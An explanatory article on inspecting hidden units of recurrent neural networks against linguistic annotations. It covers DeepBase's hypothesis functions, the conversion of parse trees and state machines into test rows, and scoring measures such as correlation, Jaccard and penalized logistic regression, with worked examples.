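# Query-based inspection of hidden units in recurrent neural networks against linguistic annotations

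## What is being inspected, and why with queries?

An inspection query is a short request, written in code, for the parts of a trained neural network whose behaviour follows a pattern a person can name. Here the networks are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector of numbers from each step to the next. The pattern is usually a linguistic annotation, a label that people or a parser attach to text, such as "this word is a verb" or "this character is inside a noun phrase". The query returns a table with a score for each pairing of a network part and a pattern. The main system for such queries is DeepBase, which a group centred on Columbia University developed in 2018 and 2019. Most of the related experiments on recurrent networks date from 2016 to 2020.

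Training adjusts a translation network's weights to improve its translations, but nobody gives it a grammar. The network may still develop some internal counterpart of nouns and verbs, or it may rely on word sequences alone. The motive for inspecting its hidden units is that ordinary tests of translation quality cannot establish which.

### Recurrent networks and their hidden units

The vector that a recurrent network carries along is its hidden state. Write s_t for the symbol at position t and h_t for the hidden state after the network has read it. In the simplest design,

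h_t = σ(W · [s_t, h_(t−1)]), starting from h_0 = 0.

To compute the new hidden state h_t, the network joins the new symbol's vector to the previous hidden state h_(t−1), multiplies the result by a matrix of weights W, and passes each number through a nonlinear function σ. The same W is used at every position, so the text can have any length. A second matrix turns h_t into an output, such as a probability for each possible next character. Since h_(t−1) depends on h_(t−2), and so on back to the start, h_t can reflect anything earlier in the text.

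A hidden unit is one coordinate of the network's hidden state vector, and its activation is the value of that coordinate after the network reads a symbol. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that completes queries in SQL, the standard database language. The network reads 100 characters through a layer of 500 hidden units, so one pass produces a table of activations with 500 rows and 100 columns. It predicts the next character correctly 80% of the time, compared with one time in 32 for random guessing. It may have memorised queries, learned the statistics of short character sequences, or learned part of SQL's grammar. Finding out which requires interpreting the table.

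Most of the networks in this literature are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a variant that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the steps, and in the simple design that signal tends to shrink to nothing or blow up over long stretches. The LSTM therefore keeps a second vector, the memory cell c_t, beside the hidden state. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update as

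c_t = f ⊙ c_(t−1) + i ⊙ g

h_t = o ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vector g holds candidate new content. The other three, f, i and o, are gates: numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. A value of f near 0 wipes a coordinate of the memory, and a value near 1 keeps it. The gate i sets how much new content goes in, and o sets how much of the memory shows in h_t. Because new content enters by addition, the correction signal can travel back over many steps, and one coordinate can hold its value for a long time. Practitioners usually stack two or more such layers, each taking the hidden states of the layer below as its input.

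Studies of LSTMs differ in which vector they inspect. Karpathy and colleagues examined the memory cell, while DeepBase defines a hidden unit as a coordinate of h_t. "A unit that tracks quotation marks" may therefore mean a coordinate of either vector, and the two can look quite different when the output gate is nearly shut.

### Translation encoders

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s joined two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into hidden states; the decoder writes the translation from them, word by word. The first versions handed the decoder one fixed-length vector for the whole sentence, and quality dropped sharply as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck with a mechanism they called attention. The encoder keeps its hidden state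 h_j for every source position j. Before producing target word i, the system scores how well each h_j matches the decoder's current state, converts the scores into weights α_ij that sum to 1, and gives the decoder the weighted sum

context_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j.

On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, from 17.82 to 26.75. (Bahdanau and his co-authors call the encoder states "annotations". The word has nothing to do with linguistic annotation there.)

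Attention also made encoders convenient to inspect, because they have one state per source word and a researcher can match each state to the grammatical label of its word. *DeepBase* inspects an English-to-German translation model from OpenNMT, an open-source toolkit built around this attention-based design (Klein, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *OpenNMT*). The model's encoder has two LSTM layers of 500 units each, 1,000 units in total, and its decoder has two more layers.

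Such systems are no longer the state of the art. Transformers, which give each word direct access to earlier words instead of carrying a state forward, now dominate sequence modelling. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, which examines the newer recurrent designs xLSTM, Mamba-2 (a state-space model) and Gated DeltaNet. These designs mostly appear in hybrids that alternate recurrent layers with full attention, which Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, describe as the leading approach among the best open-weight models. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 recurrent layers out of 93 in one such hybrid, Kimi K3. The state in the newer recurrent designs is typically a matrix of stored associations, so findings about single LSTM units cannot be applied to them without new tests.

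### Parts of speech, phrases and probes

The two kinds of annotation that matter most here are parts of speech and phrase structure. A part of speech is the class of a word: noun, verb, pronoun, determiner ("a", "the") and so on. Phrase structure groups words into nested phrases. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, draws the tree for the sentence "I prefer a morning flight". At the top, the sentence splits into a noun phrase, "I", and a verb phrase, "prefer a morning flight". The verb phrase splits again into the verb and a second noun phrase, "a morning flight". Read off word by word, the tree gives these labels:

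| Word | Part of speech | Phrases that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| I | pronoun | noun phrase |
| prefer | verb | verb phrase |
| a | determiner | noun phrase, within a verb phrase |
| morning | noun | noun phrase, within a verb phrase |
| flight | noun | noun phrase, within a verb phrase |

Linguists call such a group a constituent. Many word sequences don't qualify, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) opens its chapter on the subject with a list of titles that are not constituents, such as *Because the Night* and *A Scanner Darkly*.

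The two columns of labels differ in whether a unit needs memory to track them. It could track "determiner" fairly well without memory, by responding to a handful of words. To track "inside a noun phrase", it would have to retain something from "a" through "flight" and then discard it. A match with the second kind of label is therefore more interesting.

The most common way to look for such labels, according to Belinkov and Glass's 2019 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, is to train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, on the hidden states of the first. A researcher trains the main network on a task such as translation, freezes its weights, runs it over labeled text and records the hidden states. The probe, often a logistic regression (a weighted sum of activations turned into a probability), then learns to predict each word's label from the recorded state, and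 its accuracy is used to measure how well the states carry the label. This approach is also called a "diagnostic classifier" or an "auxiliary prediction task". Belinkov and Glass give the example of a 2016 study by Shi, Padhi and Knight, who trained encoders to translate English into French and German, then probed them for syntactic properties of the English.

A probe combines many units, so it can predict a label even when no single unit tracks it. To study units one at a time, researchers can correlate each unit's activations with the label or inspect the activations by eye.

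### From plots and scripts to queries

Researchers first studied hidden units by visualizing them. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences, plotted their hidden units over time and clustered words by the activations they produced. According to Belinkov and Glass, the clusters followed lexical categories. Karpathy and colleagues revived the approach in 2015 with networks that predict the next character of *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They coloured each character of a passage by the value of one memory cell and found cells by eye that tracked line length, quotation marks, brackets or indentation. This is a good way to find candidate cells, but it doesn't show how often a cell fails to track its feature in the millions of characters nobody has looked at.

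*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) made inspecting hidden units more systematic with a tool released online. The user marks a phrase and sets a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose values stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches the whole dataset for other stretches of text that activate a similar set of units, and displays the 50 best matches alongside part-of-speech labels. The team tried it on a two-layer network with 650 units per layer, trained to predict the next word of *Wall Street Journal* text. Marking "a very marked improvement" returned only other noun phrases, and marking a phrase that began with "has invited" returned verb phrases.

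Two matches are only a hint about phrase structure, and Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the tool cannot confirm or refute such a hypothesis. To check it, they had to work outside the tool, computing the set of active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a labelled corpus and plotting the sets in two dimensions. The two phrase types separated in the plot. The researchers also found that the tool's display as a whole becomes hard to read with more than about 500 units.

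Plots of hidden-unit activations can be hard to interpret even when a network has only four units. In a short 2018 paper, *I Like the Way You Think!*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues trained an LSTM layer of four units, followed by an output layer, to evaluate Boolean expressions such as 1|0&1 from left to right. The model was right 99.9% of the time. They plotted all four activations over one expression and could see that the units stayed flat during the padding characters at the start, but they could not see why the units behaved differently on two occurrences of the same substring. They argue that a developer wants to know whether the network has learned the logic of OR, which is hard to tell from a plot of activations.

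The alternative to plots was a purpose-built script. The DeepBase paper reports an online search for the code behind eleven publications that compare hidden units with human-readable concepts. Six had repositories, four of which dealt with computer vision. Even without imported libraries and other inessential parts, every analysis ran to several hundred lines, and some to thousands. Each script served one type of model, one analysis and one dataset, and several depended on versions of deep-learning frameworks that were no longer supported. The paper exempts the makers of visualisation tools, who do publish and maintain their software. Its sample is small and self-selected, and it concedes that lines of code are an imperfect measure. But the researchers also ran into the problem themselves when they wanted to repeat a published study of translation encoders. They found no way to load its models,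 which ran on an older framework for the Lua language, into Python, so they had to inspect a different model and expect similar but not identical results.

Their central observation is that these studies share one plan. Each picks some hidden units, a human-readable pattern, a statistical measure of agreement and a dataset, then runs the network over the data and reports scores. If that is so, a user should only have to name these four inputs and leave the computation to a system, much as a database user states which records to retrieve, not how to search the disk. They call this class of analyses deep neural inspection.

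Luigi, the system in the 2018 Boolean-expression paper, was the first version. Users write a pattern as a hypothesis function, which is code that returns a value for each input symbol. Luigi runs the function and the network over the same text and ranks single units, or sets of units, by how closely they follow the function. On a model of C code, it picked out single units for comments and for parentheses. For the Boolean network, the paper tests several finite state machines, which are rule tables that move from state to state with each symbol, by measuring how well a logistic regression can infer each machine's current state from the four units. Accuracy exceeded 99% for the best-matching machine. This is a clear result where the plot had given none, but it comes from a toy task, and a network that is nearly always right about a running Boolean value must keep something close to that value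 in its state. The paper leaves thousands of hypothesis functions and real-world models to future work.

Sellam, Lin and colleagues built DeepBase to inspect hidden units at scale, and presented it in *DeepBase* (2019) at SIGMOD, a major database conference. Their 2018 technical report describes a Python interface, a proposed extension of SQL, a library of measures, and optimisations that make the system far faster than a plain Python script. DeepBase accepts many models, unit groups, hypothesis functions and measures in one request, so a user can test the same hypotheses on a trained network and an untrained copy of it. Users still have to supply the hypotheses, and Sellam, Lin and colleagues describe designing good ones as an open research problem.

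## How does a linguistic annotation become a test for hidden units?

A hidden unit produces one number for each symbol the network reads, so researchers can only compare it with something that also gives one number per symbol. DeepBase gets annotations into that shape with hypothesis functions. Take a record d, a piece of text n_s symbols long. A unit u turns it into a row of n_s activations, u(d). A hypothesis function h must turn it into a row of the same length:

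h(d) = [h_1, h_2, …, h_(n_s)]

An annotation only has to supply one number for each input symbol. The numbers may be 0s and 1s, counts or fractions, and the code that produces them may be one line or a full parser. The symbols are whatever the network reads, which means characters for the SQL model and words for the translation encoder.

Sellam and colleagues start with a detector for the keyword SELECT. The query "SELECT 1 FROM a" has 15 characters, and the function returns six 1s for the keyword and nine 0s for the rest:

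111111000000000

(The DeepBase paper prints a tenth 0 by mistake.) A unit that is high on those six characters and low elsewhere across many queries is a candidate SELECT detector. Even here, marking all six characters is a choice. After reading only the S, the network can predict SELECT, but the word isn't yet certain. A unit that detects the complete word might switch on only at the final T, and it would match this row badly.

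### Turning a parse tree into rows of numbers

A parse tree is a nested structure, not a row. Sellam and colleagues convert it by giving each node of the tree, and each type of node, its own hypothesis functions. Their example is the expression ((1+2)), which has seven characters and two pairs of brackets. Each pair yields two rows. The span row is 1 from the opening bracket to the closing one, and the edge row is 1 only at the two brackets themselves. (The DeepBase paper calls these the time-domain and signal representations.)

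| Character | ( | ( | 1 | + | 2 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer brackets, span | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outer brackets, edges | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inner brackets, span | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inner brackets, edges | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nesting depth | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the two span rows gives the nesting depth. A unit that holds a value while a bracket is open would follow a span row, and a unit that counts open brackets would follow the depth row.

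The same recipe works for English. For a network that reads words, "I prefer a morning flight" gives these rows:

| Word | I | prefer | a | morning | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase, span | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noun phrase, edges | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verb phrase, span | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a network that reads characters, the row for noun-phrase spans would have one 1 for "I", eight 0s for "prefer" and the spaces around it, and sixteen 1s for "a morning flight".

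The edge row is harder to match because English doesn't mark where a noun phrase ends. The phrase might end at "flight" or continue as "a morning flight attendant", and a network that reads only from left to right cannot determine which at that point. Its units could fail to match the edge row even if the network handled noun phrases perfectly.

One tree produces many such functions. For the SQL benchmark, Sellam and colleagues wrote a span function and an edge function for each named construct in the grammar, 190 functions in all. But splitting a tree into separate rows can lose information. In "She gave Mary books", "Mary" and "books" are two noun phrases, while in "She read mystery books", "mystery books" is one. Yet the noun-phrase span and edge rows are both 1011 for both sentences, and the verb-phrase span row is 0111 for both. A unit could match any of these rows without registering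 where one phrase stops and the next begins.

The loss is avoidable. Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2018), in *Constituent Parsing as Sequence Labeling*, give every word except the last a label with two parts: the number of phrases that contain both that word and the next one, and the name of the smallest such phrase. They prove that two different trees never receive the same labels, as long as no node in the tree has only one branch, and they collapse such nodes beforehand. Counting the whole sentence (S) as a phrase, with VP for verb phrase and NP for noun phrase, the labels are:

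- She gave Mary books: 1 S, 2 VP, 2 VP
- She read mystery books: 1 S, 2 VP, 3 NP

The third label distinguishes the sentences, because "mystery" and "books" share a noun phrase and "Mary" and "books" do not. *Parsing as Pretraining* (2020) uses this encoding to probe word vectors for syntax, and *Bringing Emerging Architectures to Sequence Labeling in NLP* (2025) still uses it. One drawback for hidden units is that each label depends on the next word, so a user inspecting a left-to-right network would have to compare the label with the activation one word later.

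### Word labels and their errors

Part-of-speech tags need almost no conversion. For each tag, a function returns 1 for words that have it and 0 for all others, so the verb function returns 01000 for "I prefer a morning flight". A single function can also return a code for each word's tag, as in the DeepBase translation experiment. Because the codes are arbitrary, this version is suitable for a classifier but not for correlation.

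The labels in that experiment came from an automatic tagger, Stanford's CoreNLP. Automatic labels contain mistakes, which can be frequent in phrase structure. The parser that Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares built on their encoding reached an F-score of 90.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-parsed English, so roughly one phrase in ten was wrong or missing. A unit that tracked the true phrases would score lower wherever such a parser erred. A unit could also score higher by responding to the same misleading cues as the parser. Hand-labelled text avoids both problems but limits the inspection to whatever text people have labelled.

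Labels also have to line up with the network's symbols. Many networks take subwords, which are fragments of words, as input. One of the models in *What do you learn from context?* (2019) splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples", so a single word label has to cover two positions. A common fix is to copy the word's label to each of its subwords. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) gives each subword the tag of the word it overlaps most, so both pieces of "purring" are tagged as a verb. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) also copies word labels to subwords, and in speech models to short frames of audio. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead averages the subwords' vectors into one vector per word.

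Copying a word's label to each of its characters makes the hypothesis row as long as the activation row, as DeepBase requires. But the SELECT problem recurs, because the copied label marks "pur" as part of a verb before a left-to-right network can be sure that a verb is coming.

### State machines and the insides of a parser

Tags and trees describe the text, but a hypothesis function can also describe a procedure that processes the text one symbol at a time. The simplest case is a finite-state machine, or automaton. After each symbol, the function can return the number that identifies the machine's current state, or each state can have its own function that returns 1 when the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise.

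Luigi's experiment on Boolean expressions such as 1|0&1 used this method. A machine that reads these expressions from left to right, with | for "or" and & for "and", can evaluate them with three states: true, false and undecided. It starts undecided. From there, a 1 moves it to true and a 0 moves it to false. It stays true until it reads an &, which makes the result depend on the next digit and returns the machine to undecided. It stays false until it reads a |, which has the same effect. On 1|0&1, the states after each symbol are true, true, true, undecided, true.

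A classifier predicted the state of the best hand-written machine from the four hidden units with over 99% accuracy. When Sellam and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the points formed clusters by machine state, and those clusters contained smaller ones for the character just read. The network's state therefore held some information that the machine's state did not.

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 random regular languages (sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise) and trained a recurrent network on each. They then used classifiers to predict the state of the smallest correct machine from the network's hidden state. Accuracy was generally not very high, and it fell as the number of states grew, up to 14. Nonlinear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Merging a few chosen states of the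 machine raised accuracy more than merging states at random. In a machine for simple email addresses, for example, two states read the same kind of letter sequence at different places in the address, and the network seemed to treat them alike. So a low score for a correct machine may only mean that the machine separates states that the network does not.

Parsers are a richer source of hypotheses. A shift-reduce parser, for instance, reads symbols onto a stack and replaces the top items with a phrase name whenever a grammar rule fits. Sellam and colleagues point out that the value of any variable in the parser when it reads a character can serve as a label for that character. The variable could be the largest size the stack has reached, or whether the parser has just applied a particular rule.

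The clearest test of this idea comes from Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with 15 hidden units to compute bracketed sums, and wrote down two procedures that solve the task. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results on a stack. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total instead. Both also have to remember the plus or minus sign in front of every bracket that is still open. On (5−((2−3)+7)) their current results are:

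| Symbol | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Cumulative | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Because both end at −1, the network's answers alone would not show which procedure it resembles. The intermediate values differ, so the researchers trained a linear model to predict each row from the hidden states of their best GRU. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive values.

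The cumulative procedure was the better match, but it matched poorly on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, and the predicted values changed gradually where the procedure's values jump. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates this procedure. Still, comparing the two hypotheses was more informative than either score alone.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) derives more detailed predictions of this kind for newer language models. For example, if a model updates its state one step per layer, a probe on layer l should recover the correct state for only a fraction l/T of sequences up to length T.

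### Extracting the machine instead of guessing it

All these tests need someone to write the candidate machine, but an older line of research extracts one from the network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, do so with L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher provides a string that proves it wrong.

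A trained network that accepts or rejects strings can show whether it counts a single string as part of the language. To check a proposed automaton, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's hidden states into a few regions and treat each region as a state, which gives a rough second automaton. They then look for strings on which the two automata disagree and run the network on them. If the proposed automaton is wrong, they give the string to L* as a counterexample. If the rough one is wrong, they split a region and try again.

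On networks trained to recognise random ten-state languages, the extracted automata agreed with the networks more than 99% of the time, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues also trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". But it never produced a good automaton for that network; the best one after 400 seconds had 134 states and was little better than guessing.

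Extraction can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test, which a hypothesis function cannot do. But this version needs a network that accepts or rejects strings, and it treats the hidden state as a whole, so it does not show what individual units do. It also becomes much slower when the network's behaviour is complicated, and translating English is far more complicated than checking email addresses. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large and infinite alphabets.

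### Who chooses the hypotheses?

DeepBase leaves the user to turn an annotation into a test, and a test that looks reasonable can be ambiguous. In one of its benchmarks, the strings look like 0(1(2((44)))), where each digit gives the current nesting level. Sellam and colleagues tested the hypothesis "the nesting level is 4", and had to alter the input to find that the units they had picked out were probably just detecting the character 4.

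Later work automates the choice of what to test. In *SAGE* (2025), an AI agent studies the text that most activates a feature of a language model, writes hypotheses about the feature, and tests them by running the model. Its instructions require at least one negative control. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

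Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Regexes*, start with a feature and describe what activates it, whereas a hypothesis function starts with a pattern and looks for units that follow it. Their descriptions use a small formal language modelled on regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use. They designed it after surveying thousands of language model features. Its three basic elements are symbols, which match an exact string; lexemes, which match any form of a word; and fields, which match a category of meaning such as colours. Descriptions can chain elements, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict a match to a context such as politics. For example, the description of a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m." is [:field time:][:symbol p.m.:].

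A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes each description after seeing ten passages that strongly activate the feature. A second copy then judges whether the description fits other passages. On features of GPT-2 Small, these judgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, against 0.86 and 0.79 for two methods that write descriptions in plain English. The formal descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, against 139 and 55 for the English ones. Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would or would not activate a feature, given only its description. The experts did better with the formal language than with the more accurate English method on 9 of 12 features.

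Some parts of this language would convert easily into hypothesis functions. Code can mark every place where an exact string occurs, but deciding whether a word belongs to a field takes a dictionary or another model. Most of the hypotheses in this section can't be expressed in the language, because it has no element for phrase boundaries, nesting depth or the contents of a parser's stack. A unit that counted open brackets would get at best a description of the characters around the places where it activates.

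## How is the match between units and an annotation scored?

An affinity measure is a statistic that compares the activations of hidden units with the values of a hypothesis function on the same text. Sellam and colleagues write it as

l(U, h, D) = ([s_u for every unit u in U], s_U)

Here U is a group of units, h is the hypothesis function and D is the dataset. The result is a list with one score s_u per unit, followed by a single score s_U for the whole group. Either part may be empty.

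An independent measure, such as correlation, compares each unit with h separately, so each unit is treated as a group of one and s_u equals s_U. A joint measure trains a classifier on all the units at once, using the classifier's performance as s_U and its weights as the unit scores. DeepBase comes with eight measures, and users can add their own.

### Scoring one unit at a time

Write u_t for the unit's activation at symbol t, h_t for the value of the hypothesis function there, and ū and h̄ for their averages. The Pearson correlation is

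r = Σ_t (u_t − ū)(h_t − h̄) / √( Σ_t (u_t − ū)² · Σ_t (h_t − h̄)² )

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the unit's scale, but it measures only linear relationships. A unit that swings to either +1 or −1 on verbs and stays near 0 on other words can have a correlation of zero with "verb". A unit that reliably switches off on verbs is as informative as one that switches on, but its correlation is negative. In the SQL model, one unit appears to dip at every space, and a user who kept only scores above 0.8 would miss it.

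For a hypothesis function that returns 0s and 1s, the difference of means is simpler:

d = (average of u_t where h_t = 1) − (average of u_t where h_t = 0)

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) extends the difference in means, d, to annotations with many labels by adding up the absolute differences between the mean activations for every pair of labels. However, d ignores how much the unit varies. A gap of 0.1 is large for a unit that stays within 0.05 of its average and negligible for one that ranges from −1 to 1. Correlation corrects for this by dividing by the unit's standard deviation σ_u, giving r = d · √(p(1 − p)) / σ_u, where p is the share of symbols with h_t = 1.

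Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about h disappear once the unit's value is known:

I(u; h) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) · log₂( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

where a runs over the unit's values and b over the values of h. It would catch the unit that swings both ways on verbs. It does not show the direction or shape of the relationship, however, and because activations are continuous, the user usually has to sort them into bins first. The choice of bins can change the answer.

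The Jaccard coefficient, also called intersection over union, needs a threshold. Let A be the set of symbols where the unit's activation exceeds the threshold, and H the set where h_t = 1. Then

J = |A ∩ H| / |A ∪ H|

Thresholding keeps only whether an activation is above or below the threshold. To reproduce a study of image networks, Sellam and colleagues set the threshold from the quantiles of the activations, so that a unit with small activations still exceeds it on some symbols.

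These measures differ most clearly when a label is rare. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on the 20 conjunctions in a 1,000-word text and 0 on every other word, and a faulty hypothesis function marks only 10 of the 20. The difference of means is 0.99, almost the same as the 1.00 a correct function would get. The correlation, however, drops from 1 to 0.70, and the Jaccard coefficient drops from 1 to 0.50.

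In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures on units from vision and language models. They either deleted half of the correct labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones, then counted how often the score fell. Only Pearson correlation, Jaccard, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both checks. The difference of means fell for only 60% of units when labels were deleted.

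They also tested how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and Jaccard both scored 0.81, and the difference of means scored 0.70. Plain mutual information was not among the 18 measures tested.

### Scoring a group with a classifier

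DeepBase's default joint measure is a logistic regression, which works as follows:

1. Run the network and the hypothesis function over the text. Build a table with one row per symbol, one column per unit in the group, and a final column for h.
2. Split the rows into five parts, called folds, and set one aside.
3. On the other four, fit p_t = σ(b + Σ_u w_u · u_t). Here p_t is the estimated probability that h_t = 1, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the weights w_u and the constant b that minimise −Σ_t [h_t log p_t + (1 − h_t) log(1 − p_t)] plus a penalty on large weights.
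4. Predict 1 wherever p_t is above 0.5 in the fold set aside, and compute the F1 score of these predictions.
5. Repeat until each fold has served once as the test. The average F1 is the group score s_U, and the weights w_u are the unit scores.

Testing on held-out rows prevents the classifier from scoring well by memorising its training rows, though it can still learn part of the task itself. The split also has to keep copies of the same text together. In the SQL benchmark, each record is a window of 30 characters and a new window starts every five characters, so one character can appear in six records. If some of those records are in the training folds and others are in the test fold, the score will be too high.

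F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the classifier's 1s that are correct, and recall is the share of the true 1s that it finds. With TP for correct 1s, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Accuracy, the share of all symbols that the classifier labels correctly, is misleading when a label is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 words with 20 conjunctions, a classifier that always answers "not a conjunction" is 98% accurate but has an F1 of 0. A classifier that finds 15 of the 20 and raises five false alarms is only one percentage point more accurate, but its F1 is 0.75. F1 does not count the 975 words that this classifier correctly labels as non-conjunctions. F1 is also a rescaled Jaccard coefficient, F1 = 2J / (1 + J), so both scores always rank candidates in the same order.

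F1 has the opposite problem with common labels. The row for "inside a noun phrase" on "I prefer a morning flight" is 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, so a classifier that always predicts 1 has an F1 of 0.89 on that sentence without using the activations. DeepBase includes two naive baselines for such cases, one that predicts labels at random and one that always predicts the most common label. A group score is hard to interpret without comparing it with these baselines.

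### What the penalties do to the weights

With hundreds of units, a classifier can fit its training rows partly by coincidence, and a penalty on the weights reduces this. The L1 penalty adds λ · Σ|w_u| to the training loss and the L2 penalty adds λ · Σ w_u², where w_u is the weight of unit u and λ sets the penalty's strength. L1 pulls a weight towards zero equally strongly however small the weight is, so the weight of a unit that hardly helps goes all the way to 0. The pull of L2 is proportional to the weight, so most weights end up small but few are exactly 0.

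The penalties also treat duplicates differently. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, a set of lecture slides, start with a model that multiplies one feature by 4, then add a second feature that is always equal to it. Any two weights that add up to 4 now give the same predictions:

| Weights on the two copies | L1 cost (λ = 1) | L2 cost (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | 16 |
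| 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 104 and −100 | 204 | 20,816 |

L2 splits the weight evenly. L1 penalizes the top two rows equally when the copies are exact, but when features are only similar, as real ones are, it tends to keep one and drop the rest. Without any penalty, the last row is also possible. If the copies differ by a little noise, the unpenalized fit chooses the combination that best matches that noise, so the coefficients of correlated units are unstable and can change completely with a new sample of text.

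An L1 classifier gives a short list of units that are enough for prediction, but a unit left off the list may carry the same information as one on it. Sellam and colleagues used L1 to count the units selected for each feature in a translation encoder, from 9 for punctuation to 372 for verbs in one layer. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, showed that it tends to keep or drop strongly correlated variables together. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) uses it to rank units in language networks, on the assumption that a few specialised units carry some properties and larger groups carry others.

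### A unit that only matters in company

Independent and joint measures can disagree completely about the same unit. Take a text of four symbols and two units:

| Symbol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| u2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| u1 − u2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To find the correlation between u1 and h, we first subtract each row's average, which turns h into 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and u1 into 1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5. The products of the paired values are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, which add up to 1. The squares add up to 1 for h and 5 for u1, so r = 1 / √(1 × 5) ≈ 0.45. Subtracting the average turns u2 into 1, −1, 1, −1. Its products with the h values are 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 0, so r = 0.

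Alone, u1 is a mediocre match for h, and u2 does not match it at all. But u1 equals h plus the pattern 2, 0, 2, 0, and u2 equals that pattern, so subtracting u2 from u1 gives h exactly. A logistic regression on u1 alone labels only two of the four symbols correctly, with an F1 of 0.5. With both units, it can label all four correctly.

The other independent measures also fail to show that u2 is useful, and some of them are erratic about u1:

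| Measure | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0 |
| Difference of means | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information, one bin per value | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mutual information, two bins split at the median | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard, threshold at the median | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Least-squares weight, both units in the group | 1 | −1 |

Mutual information with one bin per value gives u1 a perfect score, because h is 1 exactly when u1 is odd. That relationship is real in this table, but any unit that takes a different value on each of the four symbols would also get a perfect score. The relationship disappears with two bins. The Jaccard coefficient of u1 is 0.67 with the threshold at 0.5, 0.33 at 1.5 and 0.50 at 2.5. Unit u2 gets 0.33 from chance overlap alone.

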